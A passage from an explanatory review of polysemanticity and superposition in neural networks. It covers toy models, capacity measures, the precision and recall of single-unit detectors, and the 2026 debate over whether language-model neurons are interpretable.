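Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on invented features to find out whether training produces such codes. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. The network compressed the features x into a smaller number of values and then reconstructed them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

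The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the rectifier.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the final rectifier, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main results, though the Redwood group found that the conditions for sharing vary with the nonlinear function.

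These networks show when a feature gets its own dimension but not when it gets its own unit, because they apply no nonlinear function to the compressed layer. Rotating that layer and adjusting the weights to match would leave their outputs the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a rectifier to each unit of the compressed layer. They trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five units at each level of sparsity, and the table describes those with the lowest error.

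| How often each feature is active | Units with a feature of their own | The other units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 units share 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 units share 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 units share 6 features |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 units share 8 features |
| 4% or less | 0 | each feature activates a pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs, so in the last row there is one pair for each feature.

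The rectifiers in this middle layer don't help with the task, and the networks tended to avoid their effect where possible. In another experiment, the task required rectifiers, because the network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 units. Each feature needs two units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the layer could handle only 20 features without sharing.

When features were active at least 30% of the time, every unit served one feature. At 3%, a few units each served many unimportant features, and at 0.1% all units were highly polysemantic. In between, the units for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic. Many other units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for several others. The main feature causes nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations, so someone who looked only at those would think the unit was monosemantic.

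Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain why importance and sparsity have these effects. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, meaning a full dimension, while each member of an opposite pair has 1/2 and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so giving one feature more capacity can leave less for the others. The error is lowest when a little extra capacity would reduce it by the same amount for any feature that has a partial share. Some features are important enough to get a full dimension, and others are too unimportant to get any capacity.

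In their model, whether features share dimensions depends on kurtosis, which is high for a variable that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and at or below that value each feature gets a full dimension or none. At a higher kurtosis k, a feature gets part of a dimension if its importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension. For example, a feature that is active 5% of the time, with normally distributed values when active, has a kurtosis of 60, so it gets part of a dimension even if its importance is only about a thirtieth of λ.

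Rotating a layer does not change its capacity, so even a feature with a dimension to itself may be spread over several units. For the feature to have its own unit, something must also favour the units' axes, such as a nonlinear function applied to each unit.

Whether a network shares units among concepts also depends on its training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network with 50 hidden units that had to apply a rectifier separately to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that this network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that its units were computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed other features into the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

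Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a corrected version. When they penalised the square of each error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest, so sparsity alone was not enough to make units share a computation. When they penalised the fourth power instead, which weights large errors more heavily, the network spread the errors over all the features. Each feature then used five to seven units, and each unit served ten to twelve features.

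### Sharing without superposition

Units can share features even when the features' directions are all at right angles to one another. Suppose two units each carry one feature, and we rotate the code by 45 degrees. One unit now carries 0.71(f₁ + f₂) and the other 0.71(f₁ − f₂). Both look polysemantic, but adding or subtracting their activations recovers each feature exactly, even when both are present. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* presents polysemanticity as a consequence of such changes of axes, which nonlinear functions make less likely but do not rule out. If this is why the engineer's unit gives false alarms, a suitable weighted sum of the units' activations will eliminate them.

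Chance is another possible cause. A network starts training with random weights, so a unit may happen to be slightly sensitive to two unrelated features, and training can strengthen both connections. If each of 100 features starts out attached to one of 1,000 units at random, about five pairs will share a unit on average. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found that networks with enough units for every feature can become polysemantic in this way. The sharing is most likely to persist if the two features never appear in the same input, because it then causes no errors for training to correct.

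A network may also share units because this protects information against noise. If three units carry f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂, any two of them are enough to recover both features, provided it is known which unit is missing. Protecting both features with duplicate units would take four units instead of three.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply this idea to dropout, a training method that switches off units at random. If each of five layers loses 20% of its units, a code with no redundancy keeps about a third of its information (0.8⁵). An error-correcting code could carry information through all five layers at 80% of the original capacity. They also found that networks trained with more dropout concentrated the variance of their activations in fewer directions, a sign of redundancy.

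However, redundancy does not have to make units polysemantic, because a network can also protect a feature by duplicating its unit. This may be why heavy dropout made units more selective in Gale and colleagues' small networks, which had plenty of spare units. Sharing units makes more sense when they are scarce.

Finally, a unit that seems to respond to several concepts may respond to a single concept that we have failed to recognise. For example, a unit that tracks the entropy of a gas, roughly its disorder, would become more active when the gas warms up and when two gases mix. The unit would look polysemantic to someone who had never heard of entropy.

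Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied a simpler example, units that respond to a word whatever it means. A unit that is active for both "river bank" and "savings bank" may just detect the word "bank", even though it seems to combine two unrelated concepts. They measured how similar the activations were for one word used with two meanings, and for two words with the same meaning. In all nine language models they tested, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did.

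In GPT-2, an early language model, this effect was strongest in the first layers. Elhage and colleagues had observed that units in the first layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, and suggested superposition as the reason. The layer might need many rare features, for instance to distinguish the English word "die" from the German one. Units that detect words could also explain some of these observations.

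Word detection probably accounts for only a small part of polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for it in GPT-2, they reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the units that a standard measure had counted as polysemantic. They consider this estimate conservative, but word detection could be the main cause only if the true share were much higher.

### Telling the causes apart

The causes predict different results, although several can operate in the same layer.

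| Cause | What an experimenter should find |
|---|---|
| Superposition | The layer has more recoverable features than dimensions, and reading errors increase when several features appear together. |
| Rotated features | The layer has no more features than dimensions, and a single rotation gives every feature its own axis. |
| Chance at the start of training | Units share features despite spare capacity, and different starting weights lead to different pairings. |
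| Redundant coding | Features remain readable after the loss of a few units, and redundancy increases with noise during training. |
| An unrecognised concept | One description predicts the unit's responses to new inputs, including those that seemed unrelated. |

If two networks paired the same concepts in shared units, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Different pairings would be consistent with chance but would not rule out superposition, since many pairings might work equally well. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly affect how they are arranged in superposition. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, while features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles.

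The most direct test is to count the features. This is easy in a toy model, where the experimenter invents them, but nobody has a complete list for a trained network. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations using a large set of directions, but they choose the size of the set. A set with more directions than the original network has dimensions therefore does not prove that the original network has more features than dimensions.

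Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. They discuss some of the better-known evidence for superposition in language models, including a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found units in early layers that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. The sum of three such units distinguished one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations they checked. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not try to show that the layer had more features than units.

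The other evidence is how a model's error depends on its width, or number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues calculated that under strong superposition, error should be inversely proportional to width, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. They found an exponent of 0.91 in publicly available language models, close to the prediction. But they treated each token (a word or part of a word) as one feature, and examined only the part of the model that turns its final activations into predictions, so the result is only weak evidence about the units in earlier layers.

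Experiments that give a network more units provide some evidence about whether it shares units because it has too few. Kong and colleagues split units into several smaller ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. This reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where units had been serving many features. A shortage of units would explain the improvement, but random splitting worked nearly as well as their deliberate method, so the results do not show which features had been interfering.

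There is also good theoretical reason to expect superposition to be common in large language models. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models store information about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens. A model that stores many such rare facts has far more potential features than units, and almost all of those features are absent at any moment. Toy models trained under these conditions consistently use superposition. Even if superposition is common, however, it may not be the reason that a particular unit is polysemantic.

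### Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity

According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". Both terms describe units that respond to more than one thing, but it is useful to distinguish them. A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated properties, such as lipstick and wild boars, while a unit with mixed selectivity responds to variables that an animal or network needs to combine, such as the shape a monkey sees and the rule it must follow.

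In superposition, any effect of one feature on the reading of another is an error, whereas the mixing in mixed selectivity can itself help the next stage of processing, as Rigotti and colleagues argued for the prefrontal cortex.

The two also differ in how often the things they mix occur together. Superposition works because features are usually absent, whereas every trial of the monkey's task has both a shape and a rule. A code like h = f₁ − f₂ fails whenever both features are active, so it would be useless if both were active on every trial.

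Mixing can make the original variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues describe 2015 calculations by Orhan and Ma on model neurons whose responses were weighted averages of their responses to two separate stimuli. The mixing reduced the accuracy with which a decoder could recover both stimuli, and reduced it more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. But the calculations cover only certain kinds of decoder, not the rectifiers that suppress interference in the toy models, so they do not show that superposition would reduce accuracy as much. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing may suit tasks that require some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

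Multiplication is a task of this kind. A network can multiply two numbers by using units that respond to their sum and their difference, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. An experimenter who varied one number at a time would find that a unit for x + y responds to both and might call it polysemantic. But with only two variables, the network has no need to save space. The unit responds to both numbers because their sum is a step in calculating the product.

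## What single units in image and language models respond to

Whether a unit looks polysemantic depends partly on how we measure its responses. Researchers often collect the inputs that activate a unit most and look for what those inputs have in common. This can make the unit seem much more selective than it is.

### How selective is a dog unit?

A unit in an image model can fire on most dog pictures even though most of the pictures it fires on have no dog. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of dog pictures and 5% of other pictures, and 1% of all pictures contain a dog. Out of 10,000 pictures, it fires on 90 of the 100 with dogs and 495 of the 9,900 without. Only 90 of the 585 pictures it fires on, or about 15%, contain a dog.

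A unit's precision is the share of its firings that are for dogs, and its recall is the share of dogs that make it fire. This unit has high recall and low precision. Precision also depends on how common dogs are in the test. If half the test pictures were dogs, the same unit would have a precision of 95%. Suppose instead that an alarm for texts about explosives had the same two firing rates, one for texts on that subject and one for all others. If one text in 10,000 were about explosives, about one in 560 of its alarms would be correct.

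Some common measures of selectivity ignore how rare the concept is. One compares the unit's average activation for dogs, μ₁, with its average for everything else, μ₂:

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the unit averages 0.9 for dog pictures and 0.05 for other pictures, and the score is 0.89 out of 1. Another measure is the probability that a random dog picture activates the unit more than a random picture without a dog, counting ties as half, which is 0.925 here. Both figures are correct, but a reader could not tell from them that 85% of the firings are responses to pictures without a dog.

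Real units have graded activations, so precision and recall also depend on where we set the threshold. The table continues the example with invented numbers for the same 10,000 pictures.

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Dogs | Other pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 90% |
| Above 50% | 70 | 50 | 58% | 70% |
| Above 80% | 30 | 1 | 97% | 30% |

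At least 19 of the 20 pictures that activate the unit most strongly show dogs. But of the 465 pictures that activate it at up to half its maximum, only 20 show dogs, and most of the rest could be cars. Looking only at the top 20 is even more misleading with a larger set of pictures, because the top 20 out of a million are more extreme and less typical of the unit's activity. A fair description therefore has to give precision and recall over the whole range of activation.

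A unit's range of activation can also contain information that a single threshold discards. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that in language models, even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also responded to other concepts, but different concepts tended to produce activations in ranges that overlapped little. An alarm that went off only within its concept's range might then avoid many false alarms. However, a concept that nobody tested could fall in the same range. And if the strength of activation identifies the concept, it can't also indicate how strongly the concept is present. A single cone has the same ambiguity.

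Even a description that fits a unit well needs to be compared with results from an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which a standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the emotions of people in photographs.

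### Cats, cars and comic books

Some early object units found in image models were not much more accurate than a simple baseline. In 2012 Le and colleagues trained a network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Its best unit for faces distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time.

The best-known polysemantic unit is in InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers generated images that would activate it strongly, to check whether cats and cars shared some simple visual property, such as a rounded shape. The images instead showed distinct cat parts and car parts.

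They also traced how the network detected cars. In one layer, a unit combined windows, car bodies and wheels into a fairly clean car detector. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread across several units that mainly detected dogs. The researchers took this as evidence of superposition, because a network could use fewer units by representing cars in its dog-detecting units if cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

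Units in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, looked more like the concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes one unit that responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". The unit can't be detecting one visual pattern, since the word looks nothing like the costume.

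Responding to both words and pictures also caused errors. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This counts as a false alarm if the concept is defined as "iPods", but not if it is defined as "anything to do with iPods".

Goh and colleagues also studied a unit for Donald Trump across its full range of activation. Photographs of Trump activated it most strongly, and associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. The unit would seem to respond to one man if only its strongest activations were examined, but with the weaker ones included, it seems to respond to something more like his political circle.

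In 2020, Gale, Bowers and colleagues tested whether image classifiers have units that can properly be called object detectors. They applied several measures of selectivity to units in the classifier AlexNet, then tested units that earlier researchers had described as object detectors in two other networks. The most selective units missed many pictures of their preferred class, responded to many pictures of other classes, or both. Comparing average activations overestimated selectivity, as did measuring precision only among a unit's strongest activations.

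This is strong evidence that the units do not detect the classes the networks were trained to recognise, but weaker evidence that they do not detect other concepts. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures, has about 120 breeds of dog among its 1,000 classes. If each breed were equally common, a unit that responded to every dog and nothing else would have a precision of less than 1% for any one breed. Network Dissection, a method that compares units with labelled regions of pictures, can test for a wider range of concepts, but only those someone has labelled.

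### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Another approach does not require choosing the concepts in advance. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people one set of pictures that activated a unit strongly and another that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. People who recognised the pattern could answer correctly even if they could not name the concept.

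*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reported more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old, and neither larger models nor more training data helped. People only had to tell a strongly activating picture from a weakly activating one, so a unit could score well while responding moderately to hundreds of unrelated things.

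Colin and colleagues used similar tests to compare units with learned features, which here were directions found by factorising a whole layer's activations. Their 2024 paper, *Local vs Distributed Representations*, describes three experiments with 560 participants in total. Participants found the learned features easier to interpret than the units, especially in the deepest layers. The learned features also contributed more to the model's decisions, so they were not easier to interpret simply because the researchers had chosen features the network barely used.

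The results show that people trying to understand that network had better axes available than single units. The units may still have been meaningful, since a unit can follow a recognisable pattern while a learned feature follows a clearer one. The learned features' advantage in the deepest layers is relevant to the 2026 dispute about image models, which is about those layers.

### From the sentiment neuron to automated explanations

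The most famous unit in a language model is the sentiment neuron, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI found in a network they trained in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was trained without sentiment labels, yet this one unit out of 4,096 was enough to classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy. A classifier that used all the units reached 92.9%.

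This is good evidence that the unit carried the concept, but other units may have carried it too. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest found that a classifier worked almost as well without the sentiment neuron, and that a classifier using 100 randomly chosen units could outperform the sentiment neuron alone. A classifier could therefore read sentiment from the sentiment neuron or from many of the other units, but this does not show which of them the network itself used.

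Later language models were transformers, which process text as tokens and alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers transform the information at each token. The units that researchers usually call neurons are in the middle of each MLP layer.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features of text in seven language models, limiting each classifier to a few neurons. If a classifier using one neuron did nearly as well as one using many, that neuron was a good candidate for representing the feature. Middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to the general context of a passage, such as whether it was in French. In early layers, detecting a feature more often took a combination of neurons, such as the group that distinguishes a particular compound word.

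The same year, researchers at OpenAI tried to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 of them. The method of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated the neuron, with the activation marked at each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on other passages.
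3. The researchers scored the explanation by how well the predicted activations correlated with the real ones.

About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that scored above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 means that the explanation accounts for only about half of the variation in the neuron's activation. The test passages included some that activated the neuron strongly, and scores were lower on random text. A low score could mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that GPT-4 couldn't predict activations from a correct explanation.

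A description of what a neuron responds to can seem to fit and still be wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences in one collection of text often seemed to share a simple concept, but its top sentences in another collection seemed to share a different one. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so the paper recommends testing any explanation on several collections.

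In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons by taking them literally. If an explanation names a concept, the neuron should activate on all texts about that concept (recall) and only on those texts (precision). Even the explanations that had scored highest made many errors. Changing the neurons also had little or none of the effect on the model that the explanations implied.

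### The case for neurons in 2026

Many researchers concluded that individual neurons were the wrong units to interpret. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Researchers increasingly used sparse autoencoders to look for features instead.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to describe both the cat-and-car unit and the circuit that seemed to store information about cars in dog units. On re-examining that circuit, Cammarata found that no later unit uses the combination of dog units to recover the car. If no unit uses the combination, it does not serve as storage for cars, even if an experimenter can decode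 them from it.

Cammarata also retrained image classifiers with architectural changes that helped the later layers to learn. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after the changes, with the same model size and training data. Across networks that varied 300-fold in size, smaller ones had units for broader concepts, such as one unit for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for different kinds. Under superposition, unrelated concepts should share units when a network has too few, so this result counts against superposition as an explanation for these networks.

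It is less clear how far the result extends. Classifying pictures into 1,000 classes takes far fewer concepts than storing facts about millions of rare names, so a language model may need much more superposition. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that newer image models were no easier to interpret than the original InceptionV1. The two studies used different networks and standards, and Cammarata's figure depends on a judgment about what counts as interpretable. Running Zimmermann and colleagues' test on the retrained networks would be a good way to check that figure.

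For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its response to related patterns during training. One neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron combined unrelated things. The examples may have nothing in common apart from the chain that connects them, which makes this different from a single concept that we have failed to recognise.

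Such a neuron still contradicts the first of the four claims, that a unit responds to only one concept. An engineer who used it to detect "do it yourself" would get false alarms from other words containing "iy", even if the neuron developed these responses for a sensible reason. But its errors would be easier to anticipate than those of a neuron that combined concepts arbitrarily, because the engineer could look for related patterns.

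Cammarata's estimate for a language model, Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of the rectifier. The first factor acts as a gate because the activation is close to zero when g·x is very negative. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or negative, depending on u·x. Positive and negative activations can therefore represent different kinds of input, and they have opposite effects on the next stage.

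Counting poles gives a higher success rate than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles responded mainly to one concept and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would do so in 81% of neurons. Even those neurons might respond to two concepts, one for each sign. This matters little to an engineer, who can set an alarm for just one sign, but it matters for the claim that one neuron stands for one concept. The two-sided cells in monkeys' V1 and V4 raise the same issue.

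The 90% is also hard to compare with the 1.7% that OpenAI's researchers found, because it comes from a different model, better tools and a different standard. Cammarata notes that the figure is preliminary and changes with how many weak activations we count and what we regard as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The analysis missed this at first because it covered only the preceding text.

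### Predicting when a neuron will fire

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This type of model divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues looked at the text that activated a neuron and also traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They grouped its activations into modes, each with its own pattern of connections. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their effects, though the researchers say that some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, possibly because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

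AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used each description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. It could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is good evidence that the descriptions identified something the neurons respond to, because a description that merely fitted a few examples would be unlikely to lead to passages with stronger activation.

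The 95% figure has the same weakness as the dog unit. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those and 5% of the rest. Then only about 16% of the passages it accepts would activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which a model had to predict the activation at each token. They switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the predicted ones, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

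All these results hold best for strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero for each token increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. If weak activations do little, describing them inaccurately matters less for understanding the model.

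In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) checked that sparsity result on 23 open models. Under the same limit on the increase in loss, larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if each neuron has a short, accurate description, explaining one prediction could require a very large number of descriptions.

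Inneratom-ai also found that the result depended on which neurons were counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When the shared expert's neurons were included, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model can also look selective because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, which gives its neurons fewer chances to respond to something unrelated. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not check the model that Tigges and colleagues studied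 or test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### What a neuron contributes

A neuron can respond to several unrelated inputs and still have one consistent effect. In a language model, each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that layers read and add to. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to this stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

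One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely, both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. Describing the neuron by its effect on the output gives it a single label. Lehky and Sejnowski had this sort of advantage in mind when they proposed studying a neuron's projective field.

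However, the right label for the neuron depends on what the label is for. An engineer who used the neuron to detect password cracking would get false alarms on text from the Bible. Shone and Dunlap's result supports the view that a neuron usually does one thing for the rest of the model, but not the view that it responds to only one subject.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how clean neurons could exist alongside superposition. Every layer shares the residual stream, so the stream needs much more compression than the MLP neurons do. Linsefors argues that if both used superposition, interference would cause too much noise. This is a prediction from theory, including work on toy models, rather than a measurement of how many features each part of a large model contains. If it is right, we could infer little about the neurons from evidence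 of superposition in the residual stream.

### Where neurons still fail

Weak activations remain the clearest problem. Tigges and colleagues can describe a neuron's strong activations well, but an engineer may need to detect a faint or indirect reference to explosives. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to methods that assign each neuron a single description, which tend to produce vague generalisations when a neuron responds to several patterns. Describing each pattern separately should help, but the neuron's activation alone still won't show which pattern caused it.

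Early layers also pose a problem because they often need a combination of neurons to represent one feature. An early neuron that detects a word regardless of its meaning is easy to describe, but it cannot distinguish the meanings of "bank".

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together. They left out the final two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons. The groups they found explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts.

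Rare, specific phrases usually don't have a neuron of their own. Llama has a neuron for "John", but it needs other neurons to distinguish John the Ripper, a password cracker, from John the Apostle. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to that fact. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, similarly found that the days of the week share a core group of neurons, while each day also has some of its own. As in the sparse code where a dog, a cat and a horse share a unit for "animal", each neuron can be interpretable even though only the combination identifies the item.

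Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not work when they matter most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. A description would miss a rare mode that never appears in the test text, as we would expect from Bolukbasi and colleagues' results with different text collections.

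Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A single neuron is therefore most useful as a detector when there are no labelled examples. When there are enough to train a classifier, a weighted sum of many units is usually better.

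## Whether a network's own units are better axes than random ones

Training a classifier on labelled examples can find the best direction in a layer for a concept, so the classifier usually outperforms a single neuron. The third of the four claims requires only that a unit be a better axis for a concept than an arbitrary direction in the same layer.

### The rotation test

Suppose one unit responds only to dogs and another only to cars. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new axes, each a weighted sum of the two units with weights of 0.71 or −0.71.

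| Picture | Dog unit | Car unit | First rotated axis | Second rotated axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Car only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both new axes respond to dogs and to cars, but the distances between the pictures are unchanged. For example, the "dog only" and "car only" pictures are 1.41 apart in both sets of coordinates.

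To test this, researchers choose a target, which can be a concept or a unit in another system. They find the axis that correlates best with the target, then measure the correlation again on inputs they did not use to choose the axis. Next, they rotate the axes at random and repeat the procedure. If rotation does not change the best correlation, single units have no special status. If the four kinds of picture in the table are equally common, the best correlation with dogs is 1 for the native axes, which are the units themselves, and 0.71 for the rotated ones. With 1,000 units, each carrying an independent concept, a random rotation would typically reduce the best correlation from 1 to about 0.11.

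A rotation is a fair comparison because it keeps the number of axes the same. The number matters because the best of 1,000 axes will correlate to some extent with almost any target.

### An early disagreement about image models

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the pictures that most strongly activated single units in image classifiers, and those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layers. In both cases the pictures seemed to share recognisable properties, so the researchers concluded that the units were no easier to interpret than random directions. But they judged this by looking at the top pictures, which can make a unit seem more selective than it is and could do the same for a random direction.

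David Bau and colleagues replaced this judgment with a score in 2017. Their method, Network Dissection, uses pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. It finds the area of each picture where a unit is highly active and compares it with the outlined area for each concept. The score is the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area they cover. If a unit is active over 200 pixels, dogs cover 300, and the two overlap on 100, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. An axis counts as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds a fixed threshold.

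Bau and colleagues then gradually rotated the axes of a layer. Fewer concepts had a detector as the rotation increased, although the layer still contained the same information. This is better evidence than Szegedy and colleagues had, because Bau and colleagues judged units and rotated axes by the same numerical standard. However, as Bird points out, the method considers only positive activations. The activation of a unit with a rectifier is never negative, but the activation along a rotated axis often is, so ignoring negative values may have put the rotated axes at a disadvantage.

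### Why applying a function to each unit matters

In a network without nonlinear functions, no set of axes could be special. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x. If we rotate the first layer by a matrix O, the second layer can include the reverse rotation:

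W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x

A unit in the first layer could carry any mixture of features without changing the network's output for any input.

A rectifier on each unit removes this freedom. Suppose the sums arriving at two units are 1 and −1. The rectifiers turn these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as in the table, the sums become 0 and −1.41, and the rectifiers turn both into 0. Sums of 0 and 0 also give 0 and 0 after the rotation and rectifiers, so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

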